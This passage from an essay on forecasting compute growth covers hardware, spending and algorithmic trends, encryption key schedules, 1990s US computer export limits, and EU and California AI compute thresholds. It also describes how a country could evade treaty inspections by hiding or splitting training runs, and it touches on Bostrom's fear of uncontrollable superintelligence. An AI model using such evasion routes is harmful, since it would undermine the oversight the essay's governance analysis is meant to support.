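All three forecasts hold up well, especially since $1,000 in 1997 was worth about $2,000 in today's money. Progress on price had earlier lagged somewhat behind Moravec's line. Grace (2015) estimated that a billion operations per second cost about $3, when the line implied about $1. At the long-run improvement rate of 1.3 times a year, that threefold gap is about four years of progress.

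The comparison makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, for two reasons. First, the B200 figures count arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, which is easier than the general-purpose instructions Moravec had in mind. Second, Moravec and Bostrom expected computers to continue to have about one byte of memory for each operation per second, as they had for decades. On AI chips, memory has grown much more slowly than speed, so a machine that matches the brain's estimated speed has far less memory than the brain is estimated to have.

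### The missing software

In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that computers had passed his lower figure and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent. He had warned from the start that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

The economist Robin Hanson had raised the main objection when Moravec's article appeared. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power limited progress there. Those researchers chose problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and faster chips would not supply that knowledge. Hanson added that if hardware set the pace, a funder should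 dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers have ordinary workstations and the price of computing halves every year. Human-level AI becomes possible when one researcher's machine reaches 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which happens in year 20. If a funder keeps only 125 researchers and gives each eight times as much computing power, a machine reaches that speed in year 17. With ten researchers, it happens in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He conceded that AI needs human work as well as hardware, though he still thought hardware was the limit under the conditions of 1998.

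In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg argued that the retina was an unreliable guide to the rest of the brain, and gave a rough estimate of 10¹⁶, which is 100 times Moravec's, or 6.6 doublings. When Moravec wrote, computer performance seemed to be doubling every year, so the higher estimate delayed the forecast by about seven years. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, the delay is about seventeen years. The slower hardware improves, the more any uncertainty about the brain widens the range of forecast dates.

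Other writers rejected the method altogether. The essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* calls Moore's law "a red herring" and denies that anyone can use it to forecast when AI will arrive. In their 2012 work on a possible intelligence explosion, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon declined to assume that Moore's law would continue.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) rates the early forecasters more favorably, saying that Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, did surprisingly well compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. Moravec deserves less credit, because in 1988 he predicted it for 2010 and in 1999 he predicted it for 2040.

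### Training a brain instead of running one

Moravec's history of AI, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), showed that cheaper hardware does not always give researchers more computing power. AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Budgets per machine fell about as fast as hardware improved, so a typical AI program ran at about a million instructions per second for thirty years. Budgets stopped falling in 1990, and by 1997 AI programs had a hundred times as much power. A forecast based on price-performance alone would have missed both the stall and the recovery.

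In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast that allowed for changes in spending. The forecast, known as the biological anchors report, also used the brain as a reference point. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system as capable as a brain, which is far more than it takes to run one. GPT-3, the largest language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. The report then estimated when developers could afford the required amount, assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper, spending would rise, and better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. The median estimate for that date was 2050.

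Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the premises of Cotra's forecast were impressively correct but the date it gave was about twenty years too late. Cotra had found that the computation available for AI was growing at a constant rate, and planned data centres suggested, correctly, that this would continue.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress was much too low. The wiki article *Moore's Law* quotes a dialogue that gives the report's best guess as a halving of the required compute every two to three years, or a gain of about 1.3 times a year. Recent estimates start at two or three times a year. If spending stays flat and hardware improves 1.3 times a year, a millionfold increase in effective compute takes about 26 years if algorithms also improve 1.3 times a year, but ten years if they improve threefold. An error in the algorithmic rate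 can therefore move a forecast by more than a decade even when the hardware trend is right.

The dates given by later models based on the same method also changed. Tom Davidson's model, which added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research, originally gave 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had expected.

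### Three sources of growth

Forecasters now usually add up the whole supply of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms:

growth in effective compute = hardware gains × spending growth × algorithmic gains

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors are mostly at Google DeepMind, estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms improve about threefold. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. At that rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years.

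For any other combination, the time to a 1,000-fold increase is ln 1,000 / ln g, where g is the product of the growth factors still in effect. The table uses the unrounded values and varies the algorithmic rate.

| Assumption | Time to a thousandfold increase if hardware improves 1.5 times a year | With no hardware gains |
|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 2.5 times a year, algorithms improve 3 times | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |
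| Flat spending, algorithms improve 3 times | 4.6 years | 6.3 years |
| Flat spending, algorithms improve 2 times | 6.3 years | 10.0 years |
| Flat spending, algorithms improve 60 times | 1.5 years | 1.7 years |

If chips stopped improving while spending kept growing, the thousandfold increase would come only seven months later. If spending were flat, the same halt would delay it by 1.7 years. Hardware progress therefore matters much more once buyers can no longer increase their spending, which could happen fairly soon because no company can multiply its spending by 2.5 every year for long.

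Two of the values may be too high, since hardware has improved by a factor of 1.3 a year over the long run and spending on AI chips has lately grown by a factor of only about 1.7 a year. If we use 1.7 for spending and leave the other two values unchanged, the thousandfold increase takes 3.4 years if chips keep improving on trend, and 4.2 years if they stop improving.

The algorithmic rate is the least certain of the three. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put it at twofold to sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Chip progress would hardly matter at the top of that range, as the bottom row of the table shows.

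Estimates of algorithmic progress can also depend on the hardware trend. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tracked the price of reaching a given score on standard tests of language models between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the best-value models, it fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profit margins low, and divided the price trend by Rahman's 30 percent yearly gain in hardware. This left a gain of about threefold a year for algorithms. If hardware instead improved 1.5-fold a year in that period, the same data would leave only about 2.6-fold. Because underestimating the hardware gain means overestimating the algorithmic one, and vice versa, the errors partly cancel, and a forecast of the total is more reliable than a forecast of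 either part.

The same arithmetic gives the cost of repeating something AI can already do. Genewein and colleagues leave out growth in spending, since it does not make a fixed task cheaper, and cautiously estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the cost fourfold each year. A task that needs $1 billion of computing today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If chips stopped improving and algorithms alone cut the cost threefold each year, the task would cost about $17,000 after ten years.

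The most capable AI models can become more expensive to run even as computing for a fixed task gets cheaper. Gundlach's team found that the price of running these models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered.

### When growth in compute slows

Multiplying the three factors treats them as independent, but researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which slower growth in compute also slows progress in algorithms.

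Some AI forecasts measure progress by the time horizon, an index from the research nonprofit METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At 50 percent reliability, the horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by an algorithmic factor A. Algorithms improve according to

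dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute available for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β, as in Bloom's model of chips, measures how quickly research gets harder. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growth at λ/β times that rate. Compute and the time horizon have both grown at roughly constant rates, so Whitfill's team concludes that the two rates are proportional. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

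The group tested the assumed link between compute and ability on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes use the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line, and one common slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within the families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. These results support the link, but the test did not examine whether algorithms would slow down along with compute.

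Whitfill's team then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI reaches 50 percent reliability in 2033 on tasks that take a person a month, instead of in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening in the test data is real, all of these delays are longer, and the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

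These forecasts assume that hardware keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, but the model can also show roughly what would happen if it did not. With the growth rates from *From AGI to ASI*, better chips account for about 31 percent of the growth in compute, measured in logarithms. The doubling time of the time horizon would lengthen from seven months to about ten if chips stopped improving while spending kept growing, and to about 23 if spending stopped growing while chips kept improving. If both stopped, growth would gradually fade. The simple multiplication gives a very different answer in this last case, because in it algorithms still improve threefold a year.

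*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) links compute and progress in another way:

speed of progress = research productivity × √(research compute)

In this model, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. Progress would continue even if compute stayed constant, and it would accelerate, because research productivity rises tenfold between the point where AI automates programming and the point where it surpasses the best human experts in every field. More compute brings those dates closer.

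These models differ on whether AI research depends more on experiments or on researchers' work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI systems can do all of the research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware. Whitfill's model assumes this cannot happen. To estimate how likely it is, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, ran simulations that held compute and the number of human researchers constant. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the runs.

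For that to happen in Tadepalli's model, AI has to take over new research tasks quickly enough and need less and less compute for the tasks it already does. The second condition is harder to meet. Progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the work that a given amount of compute can do. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 doublings of that work per doubling of research effort, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. But the model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute their experiments need, so the 49 percent estimate is probably too high if experiments are the main limit.

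Compute growth is likely to slow because bigger projects take longer to build, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out. Meta expects to finish a data centre of more than 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting it, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Bengio and colleagues think compute could keep growing at current rates until about 2030, and report disagreement about what happens after that.

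Forecasts of a slowdown can be premature too. In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that growth in computing for AI could not last and that the slowdown "may have already begun". It cited the cost of training and a limited supply of chips. Both obstacles were real, but companies responded by spending far more, and the computing used in the largest training runs kept growing about fourfold a year.

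The AI Futures Project's model allows for compute growth to slow and for AI to speed up research. It estimates the effective compute needed to fully automate programming by extrapolating AI's time horizon (the length of tasks it can complete), rather than by comparison with the brain. In December 2025, one of the model's developers gave a median forecast of mid-2032 for AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, with a 10 percent chance by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance after 2085. Slower compute growth helps explain the chance of a very late arrival, because any progress not made during the boom would take much longer afterwards.

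### Why errors grow with the horizon

Even the hardware part of a forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured this decline using the costs of 53 technologies, from chemicals to transistors. Like Nagy's team, they tested forecasts against past data, but they based each forecast on only the previous five years' trend. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

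A common way to extend Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithm of past costs and treat each year's departure from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new, higher level instead of returning to the old trend line. Hard-disk prices behaved this way after the floods in Thailand.

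If m years of data go into the estimate and the forecast looks τ years ahead, the typical squared error is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks. The second comes from estimating the rate from m years of noisy data, because any error in that estimate adds to the forecast error every year. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. If a forecaster uses five years of data from the AI boom to look ten years ahead, error in the estimated rate is therefore a larger source of uncertainty than future shocks.

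Farmer and Lafond had 38 years of data on transistors, during which costs fell by about 39 percent a year. The yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.24 in logarithms, so costs were commonly above or below their expected level by a factor of about 1.27. If each year's shock were independent, the standard error of a ten-year forecast would be a factor of about 2.4. In the data, however, good and bad years tended to come in runs, and allowing for this raises the factor to about 3.2.

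| Years ahead | Standard error in the cost of a transistor | Same error expressed in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a factor of 2.1 | 1.5 years |
| 10 | a factor of 3.2 | 2.3 years |
| 20 | a factor of 6 | 3.6 years |

The actual cost should fall within these limits about two-thirds of the time. Transistors were getting cheaper so quickly that a threefold error in cost moved the forecast date by little more than two years. If price-performance rose only by a factor of 1.3 a year, the same error would move the date by more than four years. The table probably understates the uncertainty today, because the record dates from a period of fast progress and the method assumes that the underlying rate stays the same. Farmer and Lafond also found signs that, beyond about eleven years, technologies improved somewhat more slowly than forecast.

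### Planning with a range of rates

A planner can first check which uncertain rate affects the date most. With the values in *From AGI to ASI* as a baseline, lowering the hardware rate from 1.5 to 1.3 delays a thousandfold increase in effective compute by about two months. Lowering the algorithmic rate from six to two, the top and bottom of the range Bengio and colleagues give, delays it by more than a year, and holding spending flat delays it by 21 months. For forecasts of AI over the next few years, better information about algorithms and budgets is therefore more useful than a better estimate of Moore's law.

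The hardware trend matters more in forecasting the price of a fixed computation that better algorithms cannot shorten, such as a training run defined by a legal threshold in FLOP, because only better hardware can make it cheaper. If the computation a dollar buys grows 1.5 times a year, the price falls a hundredfold in about 11.5 years. At 1.3 times a year, that takes about 17.5 years. Choosing between these two plausible rates shifts the forecast by about six years, far more than it shifts a forecast of AI's abilities.

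The best rate also depends on which mistake would be worse. Someone who has to finish a safeguard before a dangerous computation becomes cheap should plan for the fast end of the range, because finishing too early does much less harm than finishing late. The slow end is safer for a plan that relies on cheap computing, such as running many AI systems to monitor others. With a middle estimate, the safeguard could be late and the monitoring could be too expensive to run.

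Some plans depend little on the rate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines how fast developers should advance AI when they do not know how productive safety research will be. The gap between two bounds in its analysis is 3.3 percent if compute doubles every six months, 7 percent if it doubles every year, 10.6 percent if it doubles every two years, and 17 percent if it does not grow at all. A planner who finds such modest changes across this range of rates can act without waiting for a better forecast.

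Where the rate matters, it helps to revise the forecast regularly. Each new forecast starts from actual prices, so shocks from past years no longer add to its error. Using the transistor figures, a forecast for a deadline ten years away has a standard error of a factor of 3.2. A new forecast for the same deadline, made five years later, has a standard error of a factor of 2.1. Decisions that can wait, such as how strict a limit should be in its tenth year, are better left until the later forecast.

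## Safety rules that depend on the price of computing

Anyone who writes a safety rule in units of computing has to forecast hardware progress or accept that the rule will become outdated. Cryptographers have openly made such forecasts for decades when choosing the length of encryption keys. US export officials in the 1990s mostly reacted to hardware progress after it happened. Lawmakers who regulate AI by the amount of computation used in a training run have a harder problem than either group, because better algorithms change what a given amount of computation can do.

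### Encryption keys

In symmetric encryption, the sender and the receiver share a secret key of b bits, so there are 2^b possible keys. If the cipher has no weakness, an attacker can only try the keys one after another, which takes about 2^(b−1) attempts on average. Adding one bit doubles the number of keys and therefore the attacker's work. When the same money buys twice as much computing power, one extra bit restores the old level of protection.

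Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, turned this into a schedule. They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. Twenty years is then 13.3 doublings, so a key that must still be safe in twenty years needs 14 more bits than one that only has to be safe today. They also assumed that attackers' budgets double every ten years, which adds two bits over the same period. Their starting point was the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), which they judged good enough for business until 1982. The minimum length for year y is

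56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10) bits,

which, rounded up, gives 70 bits for 2000, 86 for 2020 and 90 for 2026.

A key length that is never updated gives less protection as computing gets cheaper, as happened with DES. In 1997 a search run over the internet, with the power of about 3,500 ordinary PCs, found a DES key in four months. A year later, a machine that cost $130,000 to build could find one in 112 hours.

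An 18-month doubling now looks too fast, since the price-performance of AI chips has doubled about every 2.5 years over the long run. The mistake is harmless for a symmetric key. At the slower rate, computing power doubles eight times in twenty years, so 14 extra bits make the key 64 times harder to break than planned. If computing power doubled every year, the key would need 20 extra bits, and one with 14 would be 64 times easier to break than planned. A user who is unsure can add six more bits with almost no extra computation.

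Standards agencies now leave a much larger margin. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) reports that the US standards institute NIST requires at least 112 bits until 2030, and that the French and German security agencies require 128. On Lenstra and Verheul's schedule, 128 bits would be enough until about 2076.

The method fails when someone finds a better attack than trying every key. Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could make a popular system much weaker than expected, or useless. This had happened in the 1980s, when a new attack broke a popular family of ciphers based on the knapsack problem.

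RSA lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key. It is more exposed than symmetric ciphers because it relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number, and mathematicians keep finding faster ways to factor. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that better methods would halve the work of breaking RSA every 18 months, on top of the gains from hardware. Each extra bit also adds less protection to an RSA key than to a symmetric key. Their recommended RSA key therefore grew from 952 bits in 2000 to 1,881 in 2020, while the symmetric key grew by less than a quarter. They left quantum computers out of the schedule but noted that a large enough one would break RSA and every other public-key system they discussed.

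### US limits on exporting powerful computers

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export powerful computers to many countries, because it feared that buyers would use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. It rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure calculated from the machine's design rather than measured by running a program.

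The table lists the levels above which an exporter needed a licence. These figures come from a Congressional Research Service history, McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), and from notices collected in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006*. From 1996 the figures apply to civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia. Military buyers there faced a lower limit until August 2000.

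| Change | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. That is a doubling every year, twice the pace of the classic form of Moore's law.

Officials kept raising the export limit on computer performance because ordinary computers kept reaching it. At a White House briefing in July 1999, published by the export office BXA, John Podesta said that a laptop costing a few thousand dollars would pass 2,000 MTOPS, still the limit for military buyers, by autumn. The rule that set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS (Federal Register, 2000) described that level as "realistic and enforceable" because computers up to that level were widely on sale. American manufacturers also argued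 that foreign competitors would take any sales they had to refuse.

Each increase in the limit gave up some of the protection it was supposed to provide, though a government can hardly license every laptop. A weapons simulation that needed 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 needed no more in 2002, but by then a civilian buyer in China could get a machine 27 times as powerful without a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit office, criticised the president's justifications for that year's increases for not explaining how specific military uses at the new levels would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS also focused on which computers were available.

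The loss may have been smaller than it looks, because computing power was only a rough measure of the danger. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion also requires secret data from real tests.

Buyers could also get around the limit by linking several smaller machines. By early 2000, clusters of freely available computers had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, more than twice the limit set that August, and the audit office judged the whole system ineffective. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said such clusters were harder to run than to build, so the limit still caused some inconvenience. But in January 2001 the White House concluded there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware", according to IT World Canada's *U.S. government throws in towel on computer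 export limits*. The controls stayed in place because a 1997 law required them.

The unit of measurement became outdated, as did the threshold itself. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS was hard to calculate and ranked newer designs badly. Its replacement, the weighted teraflop, counts arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. It would be a poor guide to today's AI chips, whose designers favour less precise arithmetic.

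### Compute thresholds in AI law

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer then has extra duties concerning systemic risk, the law's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

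California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations. This total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the act's definitions every year.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from 2023, and reaching it has become cheap. A B200 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 10,000 of them pass the threshold in less than twelve days. If each chip costs $40,000 and lasts four years, the chips for that run cost about $3 million, not counting electricity, buildings or failed experiments. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

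Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without new legislation. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to any change.

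### Why better hardware and better algorithms call for opposite changes

Suppose a training run at the threshold costs $100 million today. If price-performance rises by a factor of 1.3 each year, the same run will cost about $27 million in five years ($100 million / 1.3⁵). Better hardware therefore lets more developers cross a fixed threshold, including some whose models are well behind the best.

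Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) combines the hardware rate of 1.3 with an algorithmic gain of about threefold a year. At that combined rate, a model that took 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. With the algorithmic gain alone, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, ten times the EU's threshold, would drop below it in a little over two years.

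| Yearly gain in price-performance | Cost of the same FLOP after five years | Cost of the same ability after five years, if algorithms improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $412,000 |
| 1.3 times | $27 million | $111,000 |
| 1.5 times | $13 million | $54,000 |

A regulator who wants to cover only the richest developers has to raise the threshold as hardware improves. A regulator who wants to keep covering every model with a particular dangerous ability has to lower it as algorithms improve. France and Germany's proposal makes sense for the first purpose but would be a mistake for the second.

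Scher and Thiergart give one reason to accept the first purpose. Developers with the most compute also benefit from better algorithms, so they will probably continue to have the most capable models. A threshold that rises with the frontier may be enough if the worry is new dangers at the frontier. But an ability that helps someone make a weapon is still dangerous when a hundred companies have it.

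The same problem affects treaties. Scher and Thiergart consider how two countries, such as the United States and China, could check that neither was secretly training a model above an agreed limit. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre, compare them with a record of the chips' work, and rerun some of that work in a data centre that both sides trusted. The inspected country would then have to show that its unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

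Faster chips make inspectors' work harder even if the limit on computing stays fixed, because a run of a given size takes less time and is easier to hide. With today's B200 chips, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2.8 million chip-hours, so an operator with 10,000 chips would have to hide nearly twelve days of work. If new chips keep getting 62 percent faster each year, as NVIDIA's have on average, an operator with the same number of chips five years later would have to hide only about one day of work.

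A country could also spread a training run over several sites, much as computer buyers in the 1990s linked small machines. Scher and Thiergart describe splitting 100,000 H100s among twenty data centres with 5,000 each. Even if this raised the cost by 30 percent, a government could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts and would not stand out, because hundreds of existing data centres can supply more than 10 megawatts. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor much smaller sites than if the whole run were in one place.

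Under one proposal, inspectors would limit the data entering and leaving each group of, say, 128 chips, instead of counting operations. The groups could still answer users' questions in text, but could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this is promising, although inspectors would have to revise the limit as developers learned to train with less communication.

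### Fixed, scheduled and reviewed thresholds

A fixed computing threshold gives developers certainty about which models the rules cover. If hardware improves faster than lawmakers expected, more models will exceed the threshold than the regulator's staff can handle. If hardware improves more slowly, the number stays manageable for longer, but a low number doesn't mean the risk is low, because better algorithms still let developers build capable models that fall below the threshold.

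Lawmakers could instead write a schedule of threshold increases into the law, as cryptographers do with key lengths. Suppose they want to cover only runs costing at least $100 million, and raise the computing threshold by 30% a year to keep up with hardware. After ten years it is almost 14 times as high. If price-performance has risen by 50% a year, a run at the threshold costs only $24 million, and the law burdens developers it was supposed to spare. If price-performance has risen by only 15% a year, the run costs $341 million, and a developer spending $300 million is not covered. Lawmakers can't guard against such errors as easily as cryptographers, who can add a few spare bits to a key, because a lower threshold creates substantial work for developers and regulators.

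A schedule that lowers its threshold as a particular ability takes less computing to reach is even less reliable. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from twofold to sixfold a year or more, so after five years the right threshold could be 32 or nearly 8,000 times lower than today's. The pace of hardware improvement doesn't affect which models such a schedule covers, but it does affect how many developers can afford to train them. With faster hardware, small companies and universities would come under the rule sooner.

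Regular reviews let governments base the limits on actual prices instead of a forecast. In 1999 President Clinton asked advisers to review the computer limits every six months, according to the White House's *Statement by the President* (2000). But the law required a 180-day wait after a report to Congress before the government could raise one of the limits, the level at which exporters had to notify it of a sale. The rule could therefore lag the market by up to a year, during which computers would become about 1.6 times as powerful if their power doubled every 18 months. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

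If hardware improves faster than expected, a periodically reviewed threshold is wrong only until the next review, provided officials then act. Slower progress could be more awkward, because a regulator who had raised the threshold in anticipation of faster progress would have to lower it and reimpose duties on companies that had just escaped them. Every change in the table of export limits was an increase. Reviews are likely to err towards raising the threshold, because companies complain about rules that cover them and few people notice a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

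### Testing what a system can do

A regulator can also test a model's abilities directly. Article 51 already treats a model as a systemic risk if evaluations show high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, however few FLOP its training took. Such a rule does not need a new compute threshold whenever chips or algorithms improve.

Tests have weaknesses too, because a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, and a regulator needs some way to find the models worth testing. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluation is still in its early stages. Martino Lena (2026) adds in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. The EU's AI Office can run its own evaluations,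 but it would need to know about these choices to judge a developer's results.

Test results also depend on the price of computing, because many models do better when they can spend more computation on a problem. If price-performance rises 30% a year, the same money buys 3.7 times as much computation after five years, so a model that failed a dangerous task within the original test's budget might later succeed. The result goes out of date sooner if price-performance rises faster than that, but if it rises more slowly, a tester who used a very large budget to allow for future users may have restricted a model that few people can afford to run with that much computation.

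Combining a compute threshold with a test can offset some of the faults of each. Yoshua Bengio and other experts support revising the EU's threshold and adding a procedure for rebutting the presumption, Bertuzzi reported in 2025. The regulator could then keep the threshold low, so that fewer dangerous models fall below it, and exempt developers whose models pass the tests. If hardware improved faster, more developers would apply for exemptions, and the regulator would need enough staff to check the applications. Slower improvement would reduce that workload, but the threshold would still have to fall as algorithms improved.

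## Whether slower chip progress would make AI safer

Slower chip progress would keep compute thresholds accurate for longer and make large training runs harder to hide. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom claimed more broadly that faster hardware is probably bad for humanity as a whole. He worried that nobody might be able to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task.

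### Bostrom's argument

Faster hardware adds to the danger in four ways, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group. Superintelligence arrives sooner, so people have less time to prepare. Developers with plenty of computing power can rely on brute force and need less understanding of what they are building. If a lot of hardware already exists when the right software appears, AI moves from human level to superintelligence faster, leaving people less chance to respond or limit how much hardware the AI can reach. Cheap hardware also lets small projects compete, and Bostrom expected these to be less careful.

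Bostrom saw one possible advantage in a fast transition, since a single project or government would be more likely to end up in charge, with no rivals to race against. He still thought faster hardware was bad on balance, because he judged the step risk of AI to be much larger than the state risk of waiting. State risk builds up with the time people spend in a dangerous situation, such as a world with nuclear weapons. Step risk comes from making a transition, such as building the first superintelligence, and waiting lowers it only if people use the time to prepare.

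He also took what he calls an impersonal standpoint, which counts everyone who might ever live. If humanity could last for millions of years, a delay of a few decades is a very small loss compared with extinction.

### Differential technological development

The argument is based on an idea that Bostrom named differential technological development. The original 2002 definition, quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), is "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". Beneficial technologies include those that make others less dangerous. For example, if a weapon and the defence against it will both exist eventually, people are safer when the defence comes first.

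Bostrom doubted that governments could completely ban a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needed no rare materials or large factories. Advanced chips do need large factories, so hardware is one of the few parts of AI that governments might be able to slow.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are dangerous. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which protects a country but also makes it less risky for that country to attack first. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could help people survive the dangers of nanotechnology, but in 2014 he argued against faster progress in the hardware it would run on. Chips are especially hard to classify because the same ones can train a dangerous model, test it for faults or monitor other AI systems.

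### How the argument has aged

Faster chips bring AI forward, but not by much while spending keeps growing. In that case, based on the figures in *From AGI to ASI*, a halt in chip progress would delay a thousandfold increase in effective compute by only about seven months.

The point about brute force has held up well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that training sets hundreds of billions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can read from them why it makes a particular choice. Slower chips would not change this for models that already exist. They might push developers towards more efficient methods, but those methods would not necessarily be easier to understand. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) notes that faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments. These can include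 experiments on how models work, so faster hardware can also help researchers understand AI.

A fast transition may depend less on new chips than Bostrom expected if AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware, as Forethought thinks plausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that AI systems can use better software in their own research almost at once, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. Slower chip progress would still mean that this process starts with fewer or weaker chips. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, halving compute makes research about 30 percent slower.

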